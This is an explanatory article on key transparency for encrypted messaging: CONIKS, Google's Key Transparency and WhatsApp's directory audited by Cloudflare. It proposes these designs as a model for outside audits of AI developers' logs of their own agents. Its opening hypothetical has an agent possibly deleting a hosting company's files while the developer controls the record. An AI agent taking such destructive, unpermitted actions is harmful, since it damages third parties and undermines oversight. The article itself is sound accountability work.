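# Audited key directories as a model for AI developers' logs of their own agents

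## Why do outsiders need to check a log that a company keeps about itself?

Key transparency lets outsiders check whether an encrypted messaging service gives its users the right encryption keys. Such a service runs a key directory, where a user's app looks up which keys belong to a phone number, email address or username. With key transparency, the operator (the organisation that runs the directory) publishes a cryptographic commitment to everything in it, so users and outside auditors can detect false or altered entries. WhatsApp introduced the technique in 2023, Facebook Messenger in 2025 and Signal in August 2026.

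A developer that runs AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as running commands, sending messages or making purchases, may keep the only log of what those agents did. If an agent does damage, the developer has a conflict of interest, because it may be at fault and it controls the evidence. Messaging services have the same conflict over their key directories, and some of them now let outsiders audit those directories.

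### The key-substitution attack

End-to-end encryption uses pairs of keys. Anyone who has Alice's public key can encrypt a message to her, but only her private key, which stays on her phone, can decrypt it. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026), Signal's explanation of its new feature, compares the public key to a mailbox's address and the private key to the key that opens the mailbox.

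When Alice installs the app, her phone generates a key pair and sends the public key to the service. When Bob wants to write to her, his app asks the service for that key. Suppose an attacker, conventionally called Mallory, controls the answer. Bob's app receives Mallory's public key under Alice's name and encrypts the message with it. Mallory decrypts the message, reads it, changes it if she likes, encrypts it again with Alice's real key and sends it on. She can do this without breaking the encryption, and Alice sees an ordinary message from Bob.

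The operator of a key directory is in the best position to substitute false keys and read users' messages, because the messages already pass through its servers. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, points out that if users simply trust the operator to forward keys correctly, the encryption protects them only against passive eavesdroppers. Even an honest operator's key servers are open to hacking and to legal or extralegal pressure from surveillance agencies, as Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) warned in *CONIKS*, an early design for key transparency. Some of that pressure is public. Two officials of Britain's cyber security and signals intelligence agencies proposed adding "ghost keys" without notifying users, in an article listed in transparency.dev's *Key Transparency offers tamper-evident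 key discovery*.

Yen calls the attack very advanced and unlikely. Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025) note in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, an interview study of WhatsApp users, that there is no public evidence that WhatsApp has ever tried it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a key substitution that begins with the first message triggers no warning on either phone.

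### Comparing codes by hand

Messaging apps have long offered a defence against wrong keys. Alice and Bob can each open a screen that displays a 60-digit code or a QR code, and check that the two match. Meta (2023), WhatsApp's parent company, explains that the app computes the code from both users' public keys, so a wrong key on either side produces a mismatch. They have to compare the codes outside the app, in person or over another channel, because Mallory could alter a code sent through the chat. This check is among the strongest available and doesn't require trusting the directory.

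Checking keys by hand also scales badly. Each pair of people has its own code, which they have to compare again when one of them changes phones. A group of 100 people has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 codes to compare. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) still describes checking keys by hand as potentially cumbersome.

People who try to compare keys often get it wrong. Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016) tested this at the University of Vienna in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*. They gave 28 computer science students phones with Signal installed, let them chat with a partner in another room, and then simulated a compromised key server. All 28 noticed that a message had failed to send. The instructions asked them to verify the partner and told them that they could call him into the room. Twenty-one failed to compare the keys, and 13 of those believed that they had verified him. Six of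 the 13 thought that accepting the new key in the error message was the verification. The other seven compared the keys correctly and received a warning, but not all of them understood it. Three suspected some kind of attack, and three others thought the app was broken.

Signal's screen at the time displayed two keys with no instructions, so the design was partly to blame. But better screens don't remove the effort of arranging a comparison with another person. Koltermann's *CISPA researcher conducts a self-experiment* describes how Matthias Fassl, a security researcher in Germany, spent months trying to compare codes with his own contacts. Planning and organisation were the biggest obstacle, because people forgot or the conversation moved on. Fassl thought that his friends agreed partly out of respect for his profession and that other people would have had a harder time. He also said that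 hardly any figures exist on how often users compare codes, so the claim that most people skip it rests on small studies and common sense. Fischer and colleagues cite an argument that skipping the comparison is reasonable for ordinary users, because the risk of attack is low and checking takes a lot of effort.

For most people, then, the protection against a dishonest directory comes down to trusting the operator.

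### A developer and the log of its own agent

Suppose a small hosting company finds its customers' files deleted, and its engineers trace the connection to an AI developer's servers. The hosting company is the counterparty, meaning the party affected by the incident. It asks the developer whether one of its agents deleted the files. The developer checks its agent log and answers that none did.

The developer's answer may be honest, but the counterparty cannot tell. The developer wrote the log, chooses which parts to show, and stores it on machines the counterparty cannot inspect. If the log showed the deletion, the developer could owe compensation, and it might lose customers or draw a regulator's attention. An employee whose mistake left the agent without proper limits could also have private reasons to alter the record, even if the company never decided to. A messaging service that handed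 out a false key under pressure would have similar reasons to hide the entry afterwards, and its users cannot inspect its servers either.

Well before there were AI agents to record, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for a machine that an attacker might capture. The attacker cannot read entries written before the capture, or change them without being detected. A developer could use this method to show that an intruder had not rewritten its log, but it would not help the hosting company, which has no reason to assume that the developer was ever neutral.

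In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that an untrusted organisation is the sole author of its log, which it builds and signs itself. They argue that nobody can then stop the organisation from destroying or altering its own records, but that outsiders can have a strong guarantee of detecting alterations, provided that somebody checks the log.

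### Hashes, signatures and trees

Checking the log depends on a few standard tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A person who keeps only a document's hash can therefore tell later whether the document has changed.

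A digital signature also uses a key pair. The signer computes the signature from a document with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Only the signer can produce a valid signature, so they cannot plausibly disown it.

A hash tree produces one short hash that represents the whole log, and the operator signs that hash. This alone does little against a dishonest operator, which can change an entry, compute a new hash and sign that instead. Signed hashes begin to constrain the operator once someone outside the company holds one from before the change, because the altered log won't match it.

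Take a directory with four entries, for Alice, Bob, Emily and John, as in an example that Melara and colleagues draw. The operator hashes each entry and gets four hashes, *a*, *b*, *e* and *j*. It joins *a* and *b* end to end and hashes the result, which gives *L*, the hash of the left half. It does the same with *e* and *j* to get *R*. Finally it joins *L* and *R* and hashes them, and the result is the root:

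*L* = H(*a* ‖ *b*)  
*R* = H(*e* ‖ *j*)  
root = H(*L* ‖ *R*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The tree has four entries at the bottom, two hashes above them and the root at the top. If the operator changes Emily's key, *e* changes, which changes *R* and then the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it with a version number. In a key directory, each published version is called an epoch.

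An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the tree under a given root. Suppose Bob has the signed root, and the service sends him Alice's entry along with the hashes *b* and *R*. He hashes Alice's entry to get *a*, combines it with *b* to get *L*, combines *L* with *R*, and compares the result with the root. If they match, the entry is in the tree. Bob needed only those two hashes to check the entry, and he never saw anyone else's key. Each doubling of the directory adds one hash to the proof, so a balanced tree of a billion entries needs about 30. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present in a log of 80 million. An older design that chains each entry to the one before it might have needed 800 megabytes.

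An append-only proof shows that the log behind a new root still contains every entry behind an old root, unaltered. The simplest example is a log that stores entries in order of arrival. Suppose it has four entries and four more arrive. The operator builds a second small tree over the new entries, with *N* as its top hash, and the new root is H(old root ‖ *N*). An auditor who kept the old root asks for *N*, calculates this hash and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unaltered. To pass this test after changing Emily's entry, the operator would need to find two different inputs with the same hash. Uneven numbers of entries require a few more hashes. Key directories arrange entries by a position computed from the user's name, so their proofs are structured differently, but the auditor is testing for the same thing.

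These tests detect tampering only if someone runs them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the operator knows no one will audit an entry, it can change that entry without being caught, so the log isn't tamper-evident.

### Four properties that "tamper-evident" blurs

A log needs four separate properties to be reliable evidence of what happened. The cryptography behind a tamper-evident log provides some of them much better than others, so calling a log tamper-evident can make it sound more reliable than it is.

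The simplest claim a company makes about its own log is that nobody changed the record later. Inclusion and append-only proofs establish this well, but only from the moment an outsider first receives a root that covers the entry. A developer that edits last night's agent log before publishing this morning's root will pass every later test. The delay between an event and the first outside copy of the root therefore matters as much as the proofs.

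Everyone should also see the same record. An operator could maintain two logs, showing Alice one with her real key and Bob one with Mallory's key instead. Both logs could be append-only. Neither Alice nor Bob can detect this "split view" alone, so somebody has to compare the roots that different people received, or an auditor has to sign only one root per version. If two conflicting roots for the same version are found, the operator's signatures on them are proof of misconduct that anyone can check.

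A log can pass its audit and still contain false entries. If Mallory follows the normal procedure to add a false key for Alice, the tree grows correctly and the auditor signs. Yen says Signal's auditors can confirm that everyone gets the same data, but not that the data is accurate. Melara and colleagues distinguish *consistency*, meaning that every observer sees the same key for Alice, from *correctness*, meaning that the real Alice controls it. Software can check consistency automatically, but they argue that automating checks of correctness is impractical because users would have to verify who is behind a name. Key transparency gets around this with an owner check, in which Alice's app looks up her entry and compares it with the keys her phone holds. An agent log needs some equivalent, since the developer can write a false description of an action from the start and never change it.

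The last property is completeness, which means that every action that happened is in the log. Crosby and Wallach mention insiders who may want to carry out "unlogged activities", but their guarantees cover an event only once someone has correctly inserted it. An append-only proof will expose an entry that the operator deletes after publishing the root, but no proof will fail if nobody ever wrote the entry. The hosting company's dispute depends on completeness because the developer's "no" is based on the absence of an entry. Some hash trees can prove that nothing is stored under a particular name. That would confirm that the log has no record of the hosting company, but the agent could still have deleted the files.

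## How do CONIKS and Google Key Transparency let users check their provider's directory?

CONIKS lets each user's app check the user's own entry in a key directory without seeing anyone else's. The app also compares the directory's root hash, a short value computed from all the entries, with the one outsiders received, to check that the operator shows everyone the same directory. Melara and colleagues published the design in 2015 with a working prototype. In 2017, Google released Key Transparency, which combines CONIKS with a system for logging website certificates.

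CONIKS assumes that the operator may be malicious but has a reputation to protect and doesn't want to be seen attacking its users. The design detects attacks after they happen, so it does little against an operator that doesn't mind getting caught. It also assumes that Alice's phone is uncompromised, keeps reasonably accurate time and can reach the internet by some route that the operator can't block. Without such a route, the app couldn't report an attack it had detected.

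Some attacks would start with a government order. Alice's app can't distinguish these from attacks by the operator's own staff, but both leave the same evidence. Melara and colleagues suggest that an American operator could argue in court that complying with such an order would create public evidence that harms its reputation. They note that legal experts disagree about whether this argument works.

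### Hiding names and keys in the tree

CONIKS stores its entries in a prefix tree. Each name has a position, a string of bits that gives the path from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The operator follows the bits until no other entry shares the path, and puts the name's entry there.

Hashing the username would be the simplest way to choose a position, but it would leak names. The proof for Alice's entry can show that someone occupies the branch next to hers. An attacker could hash millions of likely usernames at home, see which ones would fall on that branch, and so narrow down who else uses the service. CONIKS prevents this with a verifiable random function (VRF), which uses a secret key to turn a name into a random-looking value:

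position of Alice = H(VRF("alice"))

Only the operator can compute this value, but it can prove to anyone with the matching public key that the value is correct. An attacker therefore has to ask the operator about each guess, and the operator can limit the number of requests. (The 2015 conference paper used a slightly weaker function with the same role, and a later version switched to a VRF.)

Each name must also have only one position. If the operator could prove two positions for Alice, it could store her real key at one and Mallory's at the other. It could then show the first to Alice and the second to Bob under the same root, so comparing roots would not reveal the deception. The cryptography is easy to get wrong. Sharon Goldberg and Leonid Reyzin found a security error in the VRF used by Melara and colleagues, who had reproduced the error from an earlier paper and later corrected it.

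The tree also hides Alice's keys by storing only a commitment to them, which the operator can compute by hashing her name and keys with a random value. Nobody can read the keys from the commitment, and the operator can't later claim that it committed to different keys. If the hash didn't include the random value, anyone who knew Alice's position in the tree could test guesses about her keys by hashing each guess with her name.

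The hash of an entry covers its position and its depth in the tree as well as the commitment, so the operator can't reuse the entry somewhere else. Once per epoch the operator computes the root and signs it along with some other data:

signed root = Sign(epoch number ‖ previous epoch number ‖ root ‖ H(previous signed root) ‖ policy)

The policy contains the VRF's public key and can specify when the next epoch is due, so that apps can detect if the operator stops publishing. Each signed root includes the hash of the previous one, which links the epochs into a chain. If the operator signs two versions of one epoch, the chain splits in two, and no later signed root can belong to both branches.

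### Looking up Alice and John

Take a small directory whose positions have only two bits. Alice is at 00, Bob at 01 and Emily at 10. John hasn't registered, but his name would fall at 11. Alice and Bob share their first bit, so their paths separate at the second step. Emily is alone on the right, so her entry sits one step below the root. If *a*, *b* and *e* are the hashes of the three entries, then:

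*L* = H(*a* ‖ *b*)  
root = H(*L* ‖ *e*)

Bob wants to write to Alice. The service sends his app her key, the random value from her commitment, the VRF's output for her name with its proof, the hashes *b* and *e*, and the signed root. The app goes through these steps:

1. It checks the VRF proof and hashes the output, which gives position 00.
2. It recomputes the commitment from Alice's name, her key and the random value, and uses it to compute *a*.
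3. It joins *a* and *b* and hashes them to get *L*. The last bit of Alice's position is 0, so *a* goes on the left.
4. It joins *L* and *e*, hashes them, and compares the result with the root that the operator signed.

If the service had sent Mallory's key instead, the app would have computed a different *a* and ended up with the wrong root.

Now Bob looks up John. The service proves that John's position is 11, so his entry could only be on the right-hand side. It then sends *L* and the one entry on that side, which consists of a position of 10, a depth of 1 and an unopened commitment. Bob's app hashes the entry to get *e*, combines it with *L* and compares the result with the root. If the two match, the right-hand side contains a single entry at 10, so there is nothing at 11. Bob learns that someone is at 10, but not that it is Emily. If the right-hand side had been empty, the service would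 have sent a special hash that stands for an empty branch.

A proof of absence prevents the operator from pretending that Alice has no key. This matters because an app may switch to a weaker method when a contact has no entry. In that case, the CONIKS prototype, a plug-in for a chat program, used the program's older way of verifying people.

Real positions are 256 bits long, so two names practically never share one. The entries still sit close to the root because paths separate early. In a directory of four billion people, a typical path has about 32 steps.

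### Alice's check of her own entry

In CONIKS, Alice's app runs the owner check every epoch by looking up her name, just as Bob's app would. If the app finds a key change it can't account for, it asks Alice, because she may have set up a new tablet or the operator may have added a key for Mallory.

The operator gives a new user's app a signed promise to add her key to the next version of the tree, so that others can use the key to write to her immediately instead of waiting for the next epoch. Her app later checks that the operator added the key.

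A setting in Alice's directory entry determines what she can prove after an attack. Under the default setting, the operator may change her key without a signature from the old one, so that people who lose their phones can get back into their accounts. A dishonest operator can then insert a key and claim that Alice asked for it. Her app will warn her, and she can complain publicly, but she has no cryptographic proof. Under the strict setting, her old key must sign any change, so other apps will reject a key that the operator invents. However, if she loses her key, she permanently loses her username. Melara and colleagues expected most people to need the default.

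An app that has been offline must check every epoch it missed. Otherwise the operator could replace Alice's key with Mallory's while her phone was off and restore the real one before she turned the phone on again.

### Comparing roots with other operators

Alice's check of her own entry can't reveal a split view, so Melara and colleagues wanted operators to audit one another by comparing roots. At the start of each epoch, an operator would send its signed root to the others, which would verify the signature and check that the new root contains the hash of the last one they saw. An auditor never sees the entries and needs to store less than 1 kilobyte per operator, so a single machine could audit thousands of directories.

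Alice's app then picks a few auditors at random and asks which root they have for her operator. Bob's app does the same. Suppose the operator has shown the honest root to a fraction *f* of the auditors and the false root to the rest. Alice has the honest root, so she misses the attack only if all *k* auditors she asks have it too, which happens with probability *f*^*k*. Bob has the false root and misses the attack with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The probability that both miss it is:

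(*f*(1 − *f*))^*k* ≤ (1/4)^*k*

The operator is most likely to avoid detection if it shows one version of the directory to half the auditors and another version to the rest. Even then, if Alice and Bob make five checks each, it goes undetected only about once in a thousand attempts.

Some auditors might help the operator by telling Alice and Bob whatever each expects to hear. If a proportion *p* of them do this, the operator's best chance of escaping detection rises to ((1 + *p*)/2)^(2*k*). With five checks each, that is about 0.3% if a tenth of the auditors collude, and just under 6% if half do. These figures assume there are many auditors to choose from, but a single honest auditor would be enough if Alice and Bob both trusted it.

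Anyone who finds two conflicting signed roots for the same epoch can prove the operator's misconduct. An app that found them would warn the user and send both roots to every auditor it could reach, and users could also post them on social media. Melara and colleagues left to future work the details of this reporting system and a way for apps to compare roots directly.

### What CONIKS costs to run

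The bandwidth estimates assume a service with about four billion users and hourly epochs, where 1% of users add or change a key each day. That makes roughly two million changes per epoch. Most of the hashes on Alice's path stay the same from one epoch to the next, so her app downloads only the new ones, about 21 on average at 32 bytes each. With a 64-byte signature, this comes to 736 bytes per epoch, or about 17.6 kilobytes a day. The paper also gives 19.1 kilobytes, which doesn't match its formula, but both figures are below its stated maximum of 20 kilobytes.

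Looking up a contact takes about 1.2 kilobytes. Auditing an operator takes 104 bytes per epoch, or 2.5 kilobytes a day, however many users the operator has.

These download figures are calculated, but Melara and colleagues also tested a server. When they added 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million users, one machine with 64 gigabytes of memory took 2.6 seconds on average to compute the new tree. They describe 1,000 entries as about three times the expected load, but their own assumption of 1% a day implies about 4,200 changes an hour for a directory of that size. The mistake doesn't undermine their conclusion that an ordinary machine can handle the load, because the server has an hour to do the work.

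A user's device has little to do. On a laptop, checking a path took about 0.16 milliseconds and checking a signature about 0.4.

The experiments provide less evidence about how CONIKS would work for people. The prototype didn't support key changes, so the experiments couldn't measure how often users would see warnings or whether users would understand them.

### Privacy compared with a public log

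CONIKS borrows much of its approach from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Those logs publish every entry, and a website's owner who wants to find false certificates has to search the whole log or get someone else to do it. Publishing every entry is reasonable for websites, whose names are already public, but a public list of names and keys is riskier for messaging users. A small messaging service also may not find any independent party willing to watch its log.

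In CONIKS, Alice's app only has to watch her own entry, and the proofs it receives don't reveal who else is in the directory. The operator can also add dummy entries to hide how many users it has.

CONIKS still leaks some information. Alice's position never changes, so someone who has looked her up once and whose own entry is near hers may be able to tell when she changes her key. The operator can prevent this by reshuffling everyone's positions, but that requires rebuilding the whole tree. CONIKS also hides nothing from the operator, which sees who looks up whom. Melara and colleagues suggest hiding this by sending lookups through other operators.

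### Why messaging companies hesitated

The 2015 paper reported that several major providers were building key servers based on CONIKS. Seven months later, in *Why Making Johnny's Key Management Transparent is So Challenging* (Freedom to Tinker, 2016), Melara could not give a date for a practical deployment. She and her co-authors had discussed the design with engineers at Google, Yahoo, Apple and Open Whisper Systems, then the developer of Signal. The engineers liked being able to detect tampering, but serious obstacles came up in the conversations.

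CONIKS planned for operators to audit each other. Email providers already exchange messages and could agree to exchange roots as well, although they would need a common format. Services like iMessage and Signal are closed and have no such relationship, so they would have to find outside auditors that both they and their users trusted, as WhatsApp eventually did. This weakens the case for the detection odds above, which assume that many operators are already auditing each other.

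The engineers also worried about being blamed. Two contradictory roots prove that the operator's signing key was used twice, but they don't show whether a hacker, a malicious employee or a software error was responsible. Users might leave whatever the cause, perhaps for a service without key transparency, where such evidence would never appear. An AI developer that published signed roots of its agent log would take the same risk, while a competitor that published nothing would avoid it.

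Account recovery was another problem, because in an early version of CONIKS only the old key could authorise a new one. The engineers asked for a less strict rule, which led to the default setting. They still saw the lack of a secure recovery method, one that shows who asked for the new key, as a main barrier to deployment. Some companies might also find detection too slow, since an attack can succeed before the operator publishes the next root. The signed promises that cover new keys don't prevent this, because an operator can still make different promises to Alice and Bob.

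Melara considered warnings the biggest challenge. An app would raise an alarm if Alice reinstalled it or bought a new phone, and possibly if its clock disagreed with the server's. Users who see many false alarms learn to ignore them, and an operator could then attack with little risk. The students in Vienna who accepted a false key suggest this concern is realistic.

Another response to the shortage of auditors was to use a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The CONIKS project's *Research* page lists a 2016 paper by Joseph Bonneau, one of the CONIKS authors, on a system called EthIKS. Bonneau proposed putting the directory's data structure into a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The computers in the network would check each update and agree on one version, so Alice and Bob could compare what they received with a record that the operator doesn't control.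 This would replace the auditors, but Alice would still have to check her own entry, because the network has no way to check which keys are on her phone.

### Google's log-backed map

In *Security Through Transparency*, Hurst and Belvin (2017) presented Google's Key Transparency as an open-source prototype. They had worked with the CONIKS team, Open Whisper Systems and Yahoo. They wanted a general directory that any app could use, including for file sharing and software updates, and they hoped for an "ecosystem of mutually auditing directories", much as Melara and colleagues had.

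Google kept CONIKS's private positions and commitments but changed how one version of the directory connects to the next. As in CONIKS, the directory is a map, a tree that stores a current value under each name. Each time the map changes, the operator adds its new root to an append-only log in the style of Certificate Transparency. transparency.dev calls this combination a log-backed map.

According to Google's architecture document, Alice's app signs a request to change the directory. The request contains her position, a commitment to her new data, a list of the keys that may make future changes, and the hash of her previous request. The server puts incoming requests in order. A program called the sequencer takes a batch, checks the requests, updates the map and sends the signed map root to the log. The servers that answer users start using the new version only after the log has recorded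 its root.

The log mainly helps apps that have been offline. With CONIKS's chain of hashes, an app has to download every signed root it missed. After a month offline, that would be 43,200 roots if the operator published one each minute, or about 4.5 megabytes at 104 bytes each. An append-only proof for a log of 43,200 roots needs fewer than 20 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. *Key Transparency Contributions*, another of Google's design documents, gives mobile phones as the reason for the change. The log also made frequent updates practical, and the configuration of Google's test server allowed intervals of one to 60 seconds between versions.

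Google might have dropped the log if an app could easily check that one version of a map follows correctly from another, but transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* explains why this is hard. The simplest method is to download both maps in full and compare them. A shorter proof exists for maps that only gain names, but it needs on the order of *M* log *N* hashes for *M* new names in a map of *N*, which is still too much for most phones. If apps accept each new map root unchecked, the operator can show Bob a false map today and move him back to the correct one tomorrow. A log makes it harder to move him back, because his app stores the log's last root and rejects a new one that doesn't extend it.

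### The job that Google gave to monitors

An append-only proof shows Alice's app that the roots it skipped are still in the log, but not which keys those versions of the map listed for her. The operator could have added Mallory's key at 3:00 and restored Alice's at 3:01. CONIKS has her app check each version. In Google's design, each request to change her account contains the hash of the previous request, which links all the changes together. A false key should therefore show up in her account's history even if the operator soon removes it.

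The operator could try to hide the false key by making the 3:01 entry point back to the last honest one, skipping the entry with the false key. A phone would need a lot of data to rule this out, so Google gave the task to monitors, which are auditors that process every change in every version of the map. They check that no account's history skips an entry, and that a key listed in the previous version authorised each change. They also watch the log for forks, sign the log roots they see, and publish them so that others can compare them. Google's architecture document calls this last task a primitive form of gossip.

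A monitor does much more work than a CONIKS auditor, which compares one short signed root per epoch. It can do this work without learning usernames, because the requests contain positions and commitments. But Alice now depends on someone else to do it. If no independent monitor is running, the operator can give her app a false history that a phone would struggle to check.

Signed requests also partly solve the recovery problem. According to the project's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the directory records who signed each change. Apps can then distinguish a change signed with the user's own key from one signed by the provider or by a separate service that resets accounts. If the operator replaces Alice's key using its own authority, the record shows the operator's signature but not whether Alice asked for the change.

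The monitors' work grows with the number of versions, so according to transparency.dev, operators have to publish slowly enough for every verifier to keep up. That is hard to reconcile with a directory that can update every few seconds. Google's transparency team later experimented with building maps in large batches instead. It demonstrated maps with about a billion entries and a new version roughly every 30 minutes.

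Google's *Verifiable Data Structures*, which the same team last updated in 2021, describes a stricter arrangement. The operator writes every change to a public log, then builds the map from that log by fixed rules. Anyone can rebuild the map and check whether it matches the operator's. This requires downloading the whole log, so the team expected a small number of dedicated auditors to do it. The team also recommended keeping the map's roots in a second log, which another organisation could run, so that users could confirm that everyone saw the same versions.

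### What became of Google's project

Google no longer develops Key Transparency. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, with the last code change in July 2021, and the README still calls the project a work in progress.

Key Transparency used the experimental map in Trillian, Google's open-source software for verifiable logs and maps. According to a GitHub issue, an upgrade removed Trillian's incremental, database-backed map. Trillian is now in maintenance mode, according to its README, which advises new log operators to try its successor, Tessera. The loss of the map may have contributed to the end of Key Transparency, but the README doesn't explain why the project ended.

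It is also unclear whether any Google product ever used the system. The 2017 announcement, the README and the design documents don't name one. The README's examples use a public test server, and transparency.dev describes Key Transparency as a design that messaging providers "could implement".

These documents also don't identify an outside organisation that ran a monitor. The software's installation script starts a monitor alongside the server, which is convenient for testing but provides no independent check. According to transparency.dev, the network through which apps would compare roots also remained undefined. Google published code for the directory and the monitor, but there is no public evidence that anyone independently audited the directory.

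## What does WhatsApp's outside auditor verify?

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began auditing WhatsApp's key directory in 2024. Google's project apparently had no outside auditor. Cloudflare checks that WhatsApp publishes only one root for each epoch and that each new version of the directory keeps everything in the one before. It can't check whether a key belongs to the right person.

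The directory runs on open-source software called the Auditable Key Directory. WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023), a technical white paper, traces the design to two research systems. SEEMless made the directory append-only so an outsider could audit it, and Parakeet reduced the storage this required.

### A new entry for every key

In CONIKS, the operator overwrites Alice's key when she gets a new phone. An auditor can't object to an overwrite, because honest updates also overwrite keys, so Alice's app has to check her key itself in every epoch.

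*SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) proposed a directory that never overwrites anything. Alice's first key goes under the label Alice|1. When she replaces it, the operator adds Alice|2 for the new key and Alice|1|stale to mark the old one as out of date. (These labels are Parakeet's. An early version of SEEMless kept the old keys in a second tree.) The VRF gives each label its own position, so an outsider looking at the tree can't tell that the three entries belong to one person.

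An honest operator now has no reason to change or remove an entry, and an auditor can enforce a rule against doing so across the whole directory without knowing any names. Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh concluded in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, the early version, that anyone could be an auditor, because the work involves no private information. The new positions also make it much harder for Alice's neighbours in the tree to see when she changes her key, which they could do in CONIKS.

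When Bob looks up Alice, the service has to prove that Alice|2 is in the tree and that Alice|2|stale is not. Otherwise it could give him an old key. It might also invent a newer one. Suppose Alice is on her tenth key and the service offers Bob a false Alice|20. His app also requires proof of an entry for version 16, the nearest power of two below 20. Alice's app checks that there are no entries for versions 11 to 15, or for 16, 32, 64 and so on, up to the number of epochs so far. The operator therefore can't offer Bob an invented version without adding an entry that Alice's app checks for. At epoch 489,193, her app needs 20 proofs of absence, however long her phone has been off, plus proofs for the keys she has used.

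This saves Alice work but creates more for everyone else. By Chase and colleagues' count, publishing a change and doing a lookup each take three times as many tree operations as in CONIKS. The auditor's work grows most, from one hash per epoch in CONIKS to about 2 + log₂ *N* hashes in SEEMless for every change to a tree of *N* entries, or roughly 32 per change if there are a billion entries.

### Storage at WhatsApp's scale

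SEEMless stored enough data to rebuild the tree as it stood at any past epoch. Each new entry changes the hashes on its path to the root, and SEEMless kept the old hashes as well as the new ones. Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2023), in *Parakeet*, estimated that WhatsApp's two billion users would create or replace about 10 million keys a day. At that rate, according to their graphs, SEEMless would need 21.4 terabytes for the first year and Parakeet 0.87. (Their introduction puts SEEMless at 27.)

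The operator saves storage by including in each entry's hash the epoch in which it added the entry. It then needs to keep only the current tree. To recover the tree from epoch 1,000, it leaves out every entry added later and recomputes the hashes.

Three members of the Parakeet team worked at Meta, and the team wrote its own version of SEEMless's tree for comparison. Parakeet took about 19 minutes to add 100,000 users to a directory of 500,000, and spent 12 of those minutes writing to the database. SEEMless's tree took about 66 minutes to add 100,000 to a directory of 300,000. Parakeet needed about 4.5 gigabytes for five million users, from which the team projected 850 gigabytes for a billion.

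They also tested Parakeet with servers in five regions. It handled about 800 updates a second and confirmed each within 3.5 seconds, while they thought WhatsApp would need about 120 updates a second. But each run lasted five minutes, enough to add about 240,000 entries at full speed, so the tests show little about how Parakeet would perform with billions of entries. WhatsApp's use of the design since 2023 is better evidence that it scales.

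### How a new key reaches the directory

When WhatsApp's server receives a new public key, it stores the key for immediate use and queues a copy for the directory. In August 2023, according to WhatsApp, a program emptied this queue every five minutes, added the entries to the tree and computed a new root. The interval seems to have shrunk since then. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, 2025), a set of conference slides from Cloudflare and WhatsApp, gives it as 30 seconds.

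After each epoch, the program generates an append-only proof, uploads it to public Amazon storage and signs the new root. WhatsApp configured the storage so that nobody can alter or delete a proof for at least five years.

### What Bob's app checks

Under the 2023 design, Bob's app checks the directory when he opens Alice's contact information or encryption page, not every time he sends a message. The app sends the server Alice's phone number and the key it has for her, along with Bob's own number and key, so the same request checks Alice's key and does a basic owner check of Bob's.

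If either of them has just changed keys, the new key may still be in the queue. The server then replies that it is pending and the app tells Bob to try again later. If the directory doesn't contain the expected key, the app sends him back to comparing codes by hand. Otherwise it receives a proof and works through these steps:

1. It recomputes the root from the entry and the hashes in the proof.
2. It confirms that the key in the proof is the one it already had for Alice.
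3. It checks WhatsApp's signature on the root, using a public key built into the app.

The signature shows that the root came from WhatsApp's publishing program. It stops an intruder who lacks the signing key from forging another directory, but WhatsApp itself could still sign two roots for one epoch, creating a split view. An outside signature is meant to guard against this.

The owner check was also weaker in 2023 than SEEMless allows. The app looked up only the user's latest key, because WhatsApp had not yet enabled requests for the full history. If WhatsApp had added a false Alice|3 and then restored her real key as Alice|4, the false entry would have stayed in the tree permanently, but an app that looked up only the latest version would not have detected it.

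### One epoch at Cloudflare

Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe what happens when WhatsApp submits an epoch. WhatsApp sends a string with three parts, the epoch's counter, the previous root and the current root. In their example, with the two roots shortened here, it looks like this:

1001 / d0bbf29c… / e1006114…

Cloudflare checks that 1001 is the next number in the sequence and that no earlier epoch had the same root. It also creates a separate storage object for each epoch, so WhatsApp can't get signatures on two different roots for epoch 1001, even if it runs its log from several locations. If the submission passes, Cloudflare adds the arrival time and signs.

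Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* documentation, updated in 2026, describes a shorter form of the request. The operator sends only the epoch number and the new root, and Cloudflare signs them along with the time. This signature commits Cloudflare to one root for epoch 1001. It doesn't show that the new tree kept the old entries, because Cloudflare hasn't yet examined the change.

A separate program later downloads WhatsApp's append-only proof, copies it into Cloudflare's own storage, and recomputes the step from the old root to the new one. If the result is correct, Cloudflare marks the epoch as verified. Galicer and colleagues describe two signatures in the same format but made with different keys, one for the quick check and one for the slow check. Anyone who holds both public keys can therefore tell which checks Cloudflare had completed.

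According to Meunier and Galicer, WhatsApp started sharing data at epoch 458,298. One later epoch in the published record is number 489,193, which Cloudflare signed on 23 September 2024 at 16:53:45 UTC. Its root begins cbe5097a. To pass, this epoch had to follow number 489,192 and have a root that no earlier epoch had used. The validation program also had to get from the previous root to cbe5097a… only by adding entries. Both the signature and the proof verified.

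Those two epochs are 30,895 steps apart, and someone honest has to check each step. If no one checked the step from 470,000 to 470,001, WhatsApp could remove an entry there and pass every later audit. The audits also can't detect tampering before the first audited epoch, because the auditor accepts its starting root without checking it.

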